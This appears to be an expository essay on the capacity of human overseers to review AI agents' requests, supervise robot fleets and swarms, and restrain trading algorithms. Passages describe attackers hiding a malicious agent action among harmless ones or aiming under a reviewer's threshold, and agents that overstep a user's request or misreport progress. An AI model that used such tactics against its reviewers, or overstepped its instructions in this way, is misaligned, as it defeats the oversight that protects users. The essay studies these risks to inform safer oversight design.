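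This suggests that clutter does more harm than tiredness or boredom, at least in this setting. But the evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues also mention a study in which doctors' response rate to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. If clutter is the main problem, removing useless requests should help more than giving the reviewer a rest. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Acceptance improved after a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%.

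### Evidence from code review

Agents now send programmers many more changes to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If each review also took 11.8% longer, the reviewer who could handle 30 requests an hour would manage just under 27. If 27 requests arrived each hour, the queue would then grow without limit instead of causing a 20-minute delay.

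The most alarming figures come from vendors, and *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) collects several of them. Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers, reports that the median review took 441.5% longer after teams adopted AI heavily, and that changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. CodeRabbit reports about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-assisted changes as in purely human ones. Osmani notes that both companies sell into this market but finds the effects too large and consistent to dismiss.

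Other data suggest better coverage. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that went through without review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. Projects also seemed to choose which changes to skip based on risk. But not every review involves a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had reviews only from agents and 8.1% only from people, though people may read a change without leaving a comment.

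How many changes a person can check also depends on the size of each change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises older research on human code, which found that a smaller share of reviewers' comments were useful when a change touched more files, and that software with low review coverage had more defects after release. Splitting the work into tiny changes doesn't fully solve the problem. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) argues that a large change can have too many files for a reviewer to inspect with equal care, while a very small one may not show enough to judge whether it is right.

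### Sending the reviewer less

A coordinator who escalates every action may waste limited attention on harmless ones. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He labelled 125 actions of coding agents by hand, deliberately including many hard cases. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 dangerous enough to block. A guard program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer.

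An equation simulates the reviewer and its fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it catches only one in five. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when it reviewed every action, compared with 42% when it reviewed 64% of them. With a capacity of 50, the best share to review was 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when it reviewed everything.

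Turan also compared how three reviewer personas, played by a language model, judged the same actions. They agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a standard measure where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. So even a reviewer who never tired would have no agreed standard to apply.

Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumed curve. In his model, escalating a dangerous action always helps, because even an exhausted reviewer has some chance of catching it. The harm comes from the safe actions ahead of it in the queue, so the guard's ability to recognise safe actions matters more than any particular percentage. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and reviewers who rest or take turns could check a larger share. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so a curve fitted to real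 people might start much lower than Turan's.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the reviewer alert until the attacker had sent about 100. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that attackers who learn the threshold below which a reviewer doesn't check can aim just under it, so some of the checking should be random.

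### Losing the skill to review

Rest can relieve a reviewer's tiredness but doesn't restore lost skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are worst at, which is watching a system that usually runs well and taking over when it fails in an unfamiliar way. To take over, they need skills and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, and they lose both because the machine does the daily work. They get even less practice when the machine is more reliable, so they are less prepared for its rare failures.

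Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies in which people who relied on AI lost skill or thought less critically, and in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Some of this research is preliminary, and much of it concerns people using AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, so it is weaker evidence about people whose whole job is to review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, a reviewer with half the skill would have half the κ, which would double the risk at which checking becomes worthwhile.

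Poor reviewing could also make the agents worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making mistakes harder for the next reviewer to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine gives its user results to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while the agent works through a long plan. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Employers can also plant known errors to test whether reviewers are still alert.

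Practice at spotting deception may also help. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had turned against them, and found that even those who were aware of the risk often failed to protect themselves. After training on simulated cases, over 90% of those who had perceived the risk said they had become more cautious, which is encouraging but self-reported.

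### Better interfaces and grouped requests

Another reply to Bainbridge's argument is that reviewers mostly need better tools. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They favour batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, but they doubt that any interface can make up for exhausting shifts or a lack of expertise.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single request can be hard to judge. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who remembers the earlier step can see the problem.

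In one study, 80 volunteers made a total of 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. Another interface showed the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a statement of the steps' combined effect, linked to the evidence. With it, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests but took a median of 33.2 seconds. They also approved somewhat fewer of the harmless requests.

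Most of the improvement came from simply showing the evidence. People who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the difference between this and the result with organised evidence could be due to chance. But they took 38.6 seconds, so organising the evidence appeared to save some time.

The better interface cuts the number of requests a person can review from about 220 an hour to 108. If one request in ten is unsafe and the error rates stay the same, a reviewer using the faster interface stops about ten unsafe actions an hour and lets 12 through. With the slower one, the reviewer stops about eight and lets three through. The slower interface is clearly better at an approval gate, because everything the reviewer approves takes effect. A reviewer searching a large backlog of completed actions may find slightly more errors per hour with the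 faster interface.

Asking less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Others first set standing rules for matters such as spending and deleting, which cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but their blocking rate was roughly 20 percentage points lower. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. The study took about 11 minutes per person, too short for much fatigue to build up, so fewer requests might help more over a full working day.

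Grouping related actions could save time and reveal problems like the one with the invoices. The groups can't be too large, because reviewers struggle with big code changes. Osmani has agents sort batches of pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones they consider safe, and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He still makes every merge decision himself.

A coordinator can group related requests and also limit what the agents need to ask about. Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% by confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can work without asking. The same cut would reduce 600 requests an hour to 96 and raise the share one reviewer can check from 5% to 31%. Grouping related requests in fours would then leave 24 groups an hour. If the reviewer could judge each group in the two minutes that one request used to take, the mean time to a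 decision would be about ten minutes. This assumes that a reviewer catches as many errors in a group of four as in four separate requests, which a coordinator would have to test.

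## How many robots can one operator supervise?

Unlike a draft waiting for review, a robot that nobody attends to may get stuck, drift off course or fly until its battery runs out. The coordinator of a group of robots is a human operator, and researchers usually express the operator's review capacity as the number of robots one person can keep working.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation and give it a new command. Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can run. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, proposed such measures for comparing interfaces.

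Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to instruct a robot, which then works acceptably for 60 seconds. In those 60 seconds the operator can instruct four other robots before the first needs attention again. With the first robot, that makes five:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

This assumes that the robots are alike, work independently, need help at regular intervals and keep working while the operator instructs them. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide the time a robot is active after each command by the interaction time. If the robot in the example keeps moving during the interaction, it is active for 75 seconds and the answer is again five. If it stands still, it is active for only 60 seconds, and the operator still looks after five robots, but only four are moving at any moment.

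Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people compete for prizes in searching mazes, with up to 18 simulated robots per person. Players kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a path around nearby ones. With the path-planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Fan-out therefore depends on the robot and the task as well as the person.

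In another competition, the robots' speed was varied. Multiplying the speed by the number of active robots gives a rough measure of how much ground the group covered.

| Robot | Relative speed | Robots kept active | Speed × active robots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops at obstacles | 1 | 2.54 | 2.5 |
| Stops at obstacles | 2 | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| Stops at obstacles | 3 | 0.89 | 2.7 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 1 | 4.44 | 4.4 |
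| Bounces off obstacles | 3 | 1.97 | 5.9 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 5 | 1.62 | 8.1 |

Tripling the speed of the simplest robots gained almost nothing. They reached the next obstacle sooner, so their neglect time shrank, and at the highest speed players couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. An operator who is always busy gives one command per interaction time, however fast the robots are, so speed helps only if each command achieves more or takes less time to give. The bouncing robots gained from speed because they could get past some obstacles by themselves, but a fivefold increase less than doubled the ground they covered.

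The formula tends to overestimate how many robots one operator can supervise. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or stopped making progress. This overestimated how long people would leave it alone, because they stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to find its own way. Interaction time probably also rises with the number of robots, since the operator has to work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing.

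### Waiting for the operator

A robot that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed. Adding this wait to the interaction time corrects the formula. If each robot in the example waits 15 seconds for the operator, the fan-out drops from five to 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or three.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports a simulation in which accounting for the time unmanned aircraft spent waiting for the operator lowered predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the aircraft managed themselves and the operator dealt only with exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without waits predicted. A 36% reduction would leave the operator in the example with about three robots, and a 67% reduction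 would leave fewer than two. Automation can shorten the queue for the operator's attention, but the operator still has to notice when something is wrong.

*FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose the number of drones for a study of inspection flights. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs, which took the pilot five seconds. The rest were either manual control, which took 38 seconds, or route changes, which took 51. These timings imply a fan-out of nine to 12 drones per operator, depending on the mix of manual control and route changes. That is close to the eight to 12 robots per operator that *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports from earlier work.

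In theory, one operator can supervise many more robots if they seldom need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the object. With a test tube, the most demanding object, a robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. These figures suggest that one operator could serve 32 robots but would have almost no spare time, and the robots would queue for help as requests do for a busy reviewer. *Reverse to Advance* extrapolates its estimate from one robot and cautions that an average doesn't limit how many robots may call for help at once. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their full capacity.

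### Steering the group instead of the robots

Swarm robotics avoids this limit by letting the operator command the group instead of each robot. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) compares how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If robots work independently and each needs its own instructions, twice as many robots take twice the effort. If the operator has to coordinate robots that depend on one another, as when several push one box, effort grows faster than the number of robots. But if the operator marks a region on a map and the robots divide the search among themselves, one command is enough for ten robots or a thousand.

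Kolling and colleagues describe four kinds of control that work this way. The operator can choose a behaviour for the whole swarm, such as gathering, spreading out or moving as a flock. The operator can also change a parameter, such as the distance robots keep from their neighbours. A third option is to change the surroundings, often virtually, by placing beacons or trails that nearby robots respond to. The fourth is to steer a few leaders and rely on the other robots to follow.

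In one simulation, operators used virtual trails to direct up to 50,000 robots. This shows how many robots a command can reach, but not how well the operator understands its result. In a comparison of two methods, untrained people did better choosing behaviours directly than placing beacons.

The operator sees less of each individual robot. This may not matter for steering. In one experiment, people who saw only the swarm's centre and average direction did about as well as people who saw every robot's position. However, an average can hide one robot that is doing something dangerous.

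The operator also finds it harder to predict what a command will do. Kolling and colleagues describe a study in which people chose between two algorithms for covering an area with a scattered swarm. They picked the better one about 60% of the time at first, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 80% of the time after 50 trials. This suggests that people can learn how a swarm behaves, though imperfectly.

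When a task requires the operator to split the swarm, fan-out becomes a limit again, this time on the number of groups, because each group with a different job needs its own commands. The operator has even more to do if the groups get in one another's way. Larger numbers of robots may also strain the operator even without extra commands. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder and were more emotionally aroused when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

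### When it helps to leave a swarm alone

A robot swarm may need time to settle after a command, in which case sending another too soon makes it harder to control. Researchers call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". The fan-out formula assumes the opposite, that a robot performs worse the longer it is left unattended.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 21 people each steered 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to look for 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. When a person ordered a new direction, each robot misjudged it by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with their neighbours'. Every new order brought the errors back, and robots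 that headed in different directions could lose touch with the group.

Everyone did the task three times: without delay, with a ten-second delay each way, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity | Targets found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

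Connectivity is zero if the swarm has split and rises as more robots stay within range of one another. With a delay, people waited to see what a command had done before giving another, and the swarm held together better. This supports neglect benevolence, but only for cohesion. Kolling and colleagues write in their survey that operators who gave frequent commands in this experiment performed worse, yet people gave the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. The delay made them more patient, but it also left them steering by old information, which did more harm than the patience did good. The predictive display seems to have recovered most of the loss.

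Operators could also order the robots to keep a suitable distance from one another. Operators who gave this command after most changes of direction had better-connected swarms, but their swarms strayed further from the intended course. They found about as many targets as operators who rarely gave it, so no single way of timing the command was best.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that waiting before giving an order can be faster in a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the state. For example, suppose a single robot's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance from its target in metres. It starts 100 metres from target A, and the operator wants it at B, halfway there. If the operator orders it to B at once, it sets off at 5 metres a second, slows as it approaches, and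 takes 39 seconds to come within a metre. If the operator first lets it head for A, it sets off at 10 metres a second and reaches B after seven seconds. If the operator orders it to B at that moment, it stops there because its distance from the new target is zero.

The best moment to give a swarm a new command depends on how the whole swarm is moving, which is hard to judge by eye. Kolling and colleagues describe a task in which people watched a swarm move into one formation and chose when to order it into another, aiming to complete the second as early as possible. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people could learn to come close to the best time, and that a display of the quantities on which the robots were converging could help. Neglect benevolence does not justify ignoring a fault, though. A swarm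 settling into the wrong formation should get a new command, and one about to hit people should stop.

### A slow loop around a fast one

Cascade control is a standard engineering method for combining a slow controller with a fast one. The slower outer loop sets a target, and the faster inner loop works to reach it. A drone's inner loop might adjust the motors many times a second to hold a set speed, while the outer loop chooses the speed that will bring the drone to its planned position. An operator who gives the drone a destination adds a third, even slower loop around both.

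This works well when the inner loop is much faster than the outer loop. The inner loop then nearly reaches each target before the outer loop sets the next, so the outer controller can treat its commands as already carried out. If the inner loop is still responding, the outer controller measures an error that an earlier command is about to remove. It corrects that error a second time, and the drone overshoots.

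In a simple model, the outer loop commands a speed proportional to the remaining distance, and the inner loop changes the drone's speed at a rate proportional to the difference between the commanded and actual speeds. Each loop's time constant is the time it would take on its own to remove about 63% of an error. A drone starting from rest doesn't overshoot if the outer time constant is at least four times the inner one. A slow coordinator can therefore be adequate, as long as the fast layer reliably follows commands and the target stays correct until the coordinator's next check.

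Delay in the outer loop causes a different problem. Suppose a fleet is 10 metres east of its course, and every ten seconds the operator orders a move that cancels the error on the screen. With an up-to-date picture, one order is enough. If the picture is ten seconds old, the first order brings the fleet onto its course, but the screen still shows it 10 metres to the east. The operator orders the same move again and sends it 10 metres too far west. The fleet then swings from side to side forever. In symbols, if *e* is the error at each step and *g* is the share of the displayed error that the operator corrects,

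**next e = current e − g × previous e**

The swings die out only if *g* is below one, and grow if it is above one. With *g* at a quarter, the fleet returns to its course without overshooting but takes a minute to come within a metre of it. An operator with old information should therefore make smaller corrections or wait longer between them. Walker and colleagues' participants waited longer when there was a delay, and the predictive display reduced the delay's effect.

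### One person and a hundred vehicles

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested swarm control outdoors in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team at the programme's final exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Drones and ground robots searched the town for tags that stood for intelligence, enemies and explosives, then tried to find and secure a valuable target. In the main shifts, one commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, though not all were active at once. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the real vehicles directly.

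Two commanders took turns supervising the robots. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and surrounding noise, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) were above the overload threshold. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. But during a 35-minute demonstration for important visitors, one commander was overloaded 16% of the time.

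The 3.1% figure is rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, which could hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. But stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. Both commanders had also helped develop the system, so a newcomer would probably find it harder to use.

Commanders could handle so many vehicles because they left most decisions to software. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the system usually chose suitable vehicles nearby. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to get around blockages, and the drones flew back when their batteries ran low. Other people changed the batteries and monitored safety.

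When the commanders could not rely on this automation, the work became much harder. One described feeling "red lined" when he had to pick out simulated drones one at a time, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the crew. The longest overload happened while the communications network kept failing and the team was restarting with 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the commander directed more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the estimates stayed mostly normal. The number of vehicles seems to have mattered less than whether the software worked.

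Even with a manageable workload, the commander may be unable to stop the vehicles quickly. That same afternoon, the commander launched a mission at 13:31 in strong wind, and drones of one model began falling from the sky almost immediately. The interface was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not issue commands until the data returned. Attempts to recall the drones began at 13:37. On another occasion the positions were at least half a minute out of date, which a commander called "flying blind".

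Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, and the exercise supports that answer if supervising means sending a largely autonomous swarm on a mission. It provides much less evidence about whether one person could notice and correct the mistakes of a hundred vehicles.

### How far this applies to language models

The fan-out calculation also applies to a person supervising language-model agents. If a coding agent works for 20 minutes on its own and its result takes four minutes to check, one person can keep six agents busy and check 15 results an hour. If the agents become twice as fast, the fan-out falls to 3.5 and the person still checks 15 results an hour. As with the maze robots, faster agents help only if each check covers more work or takes less time. Steering a group by its goals also applies to these agents, and an orchestrator with many subagents relies on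 it.

The analogy is weaker for predicting what the agents will do. The robots in Walker and colleagues' experiment followed a few known rules, so an engineer could simulate them thousands of times and learn roughly how the group behaves. The OFFSET team tested its mission plans in a simulator first. A language model can respond to an instruction in ways nobody listed beforehand, and its behavior on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to its behavior on the next.

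Neglect time is also harder to measure for language models. When a maze robot got stuck, the player could see that it had stopped. A language model that has misunderstood its task may go on producing plausible work, like the agent that let one fruit fly represent a whole group. Until someone checks the output, the coordinator doesn't know how long the agent can safely work alone.

Cascade control depends on a similar kind of measurement. A drone's inner loop can compare its actual speed with its target speed, but no instrument measures how far a report is from being fair or a program from being secure. If an agent judges its progress by the wrong standard, working faster only gets it to the wrong result sooner, and the coordinator gains nothing by waiting for it to settle.

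Robots have physical limits too. Most of the OFFSET drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery, so even a drone that ignored every command would soon have come down. A software agent can run for as long as someone pays for its computing, unless the coordinator gives it a time limit.

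## How do markets restrain programs that trade faster than people can react?

A trading program's human coordinators, mainly a broker's traders and risk managers, depend on automatic limits that act before they can. The broker applies these limits to an order first, and then the exchange does. If prices are falling everywhere, a market-wide trading halt may also stop the order.

### Checks inside the broker

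In the United States, a broker with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without checks, a practice traders called naked access. Customers liked this partly because checks delay orders.

The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives an example of why the checks have to come before the trade. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have entered 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

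The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires controls that reject an order if it would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The faulty program enters $6 million of orders a second, so a $10 million threshold would stop it in under two seconds, even though each $6,000 order looks harmless.

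These financial checks must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer can't run them on the broker's behalf, which is sensible because the customer's program may be the faulty one. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule contains no dollar figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds. A threshold helps only if it can block orders, which Knight's $2 million account limit could not.

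### Europe's limits, alarms and kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send to the exchange. It also requires a throttle that counts how often an algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This helps protect against unforeseen faults because it doesn't depend on detecting a bad order.

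RTS 6 also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. According to ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority, a single decision should be enough to do this. To cancel only the faulty orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one, so RTS 6 requires that too.

Cancelling orders doesn't stop a program from sending new ones, so firms also need a way to shut the program down. RTS 6 requires them to be able to do this without creating disorder in the market. That can be difficult, because a program stopped partway through a set of trades may have bought one asset but not yet sold another to offset the purchase.

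The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both watch the trading as it happens. Their systems have to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. The European Union sets the same maximum for the exchanges' own monitoring. In five seconds, the program in the SEC's example would enter $30 million of orders. If staff then needed a minute to understand the alert and act on it, the total would be $390 million. Monitoring is therefore best suited to problems that build up slowly or stay within the automatic limits.

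### Limits at the exchange

An exchange sees every member's orders, but it doesn't know what a broker meant to do or how much the broker can afford to lose. EU rules require the exchange to cap the number of orders each member can send per second. It must also calculate each member's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, and it sets a maximum for that ratio. The ratio is the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one, so a member that sends 1,000 orders and makes ten trades has a ratio of 99.

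The order-to-trade ratio discourages members from flooding the exchange with orders they soon cancel, but it is a poor measure of losses. Knight's router lost money by making trades, not by cancelling orders, so a limit on the ratio would probably not have caught it. An exchange may also calculate the ratio only at the end of the day, in which case it is a form of later review.

Price bands protect against trades at absurd prices, whoever sends the orders. In the American system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, most large stocks can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most other stocks above $3, and wider for cheaper ones. If a large stock has averaged $50, nobody can sell it below $47.50, even by mistake. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a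 stock can still fall a long way over an hour, but not in a few seconds.

The last layer stops the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The first two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m.

### Slowing everyone down

Exchanges can also slow trading when nothing is wrong. IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Some orders on IEX follow the market price automatically. The delay gives the exchange time to update them before a faster trader who has seen the price change elsewhere can trade at the old price.

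Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue for a bigger change. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is first by even a microsecond wins. Budish and colleagues studied gaps between the price of an S&P 500 future and that of a fund tracking the same index. From 2005 to 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to seven. Traders had spent heavily on speed, but the profit from exploiting each gap had hardly changed.

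One proposal is to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, for example 100 milliseconds, finds the single price that best matches supply and demand, and fills the matching orders at that price. If one trader learns of a price change a millisecond before the others, that trader always trades first in continuous trading. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the head start matters only if the news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise the traders have to compete on price.

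If only one exchange adopts auctions, it may lose business to rivals that trade continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

Neither IEX's delay nor a batch auction every tenth of a second gives a person time to step in. A human reaction takes about 570 times as long as the delay and twice as long as the interval between auctions. Slowing trade on this scale helps one program against another. However, a batch auction would give an automatic checker a regular chance to review many orders together before any took effect.

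### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known evidence for pauses comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered. That afternoon, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. According to the regulators' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other programs then began trading the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund manager's program sell faster.

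According to *The Flash Crash*, a journal article that quotes the official findings, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

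The pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return and preventing a chain of automatic sales at ever lower prices. It didn't stop the seller, whose program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But this is only one event, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. Some of the unusually fast price falls that trigger Stop Logic would reverse anyway.

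It also covered only the futures, and the worst trading in the share market came afterward. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes how the trading systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell paused automatically when prices moved so sharply. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses left many shares with hardly any buyers. The joint report counted over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges and regulators later cancelled these trades.

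### More than a thousand halts in August 2015

Regulators introduced the price bands after the flash crash, and 24 August 2015 was their first severe test. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces an SEC research note on that morning. Before the share market opened, the E-mini fell to its 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. The biggest fund tracking the S&P 500 then opened down 5.2%. The SEC's researchers counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and funds that day.

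Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share. When a fund is priced below the value of its shares, traders can normally buy the fund and sell the shares, which pushes the two prices back together. That morning, some of the shares had not opened or were themselves halted, so traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss on it. Many funds traded well below the value of their holdings, which triggered more halts. Each halt followed its own rule, but together the halts removed prices that traders needed to value other securities.

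The episode doesn't prove the market would have done better without bands, because the bands also prevented trades at even more extreme prices. The exchanges kept the bands but changed how they set them at the opening and how they restart trading after a halt.

### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

Traders who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it arrives, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a model that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which makes prices swing more and the halt more likely.

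Suppose a shareholder wants to sell today. Selling in a hurry means accepting a price 0.6% lower, while getting stuck in a halt would cost 3%. If *q* is the probability of a halt, it is better to hurry when

**q × 3% > 0.6%**

that is, when a halt is more than 20% likely. Each hurried sale pushes the price down and raises *q*, which gives the next shareholder a reason to hurry. But if the halt lasts only five seconds, getting stuck might cost 0.1%, and hurrying would not pay even if the halt were certain. A short pause that nobody sees coming, like the one in 2010, should therefore have almost no magnet effect.

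*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) finds a similar effect through borrowing. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't sell during a halt, so they sell beforehand. This lowers prices and makes them more volatile as the threshold gets closer.

The magnet effect is hard to test for, because a price close to its limit has usually moved for a reason that may well keep it moving. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied minute-by-minute trading in Taiwan, where a share could move at most 7% a day. Prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence of this near the lower one, so panic selling can't be the whole explanation. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain. A share that reached its limit there went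 into an auction lasting a few minutes, so traders had less reason to fear being unable to trade.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January the index fell 5%, and within minutes of reopening it had fallen 7%. On 7 January it fell 5% in the first 15 minutes, then reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of trading, and blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the threshold.

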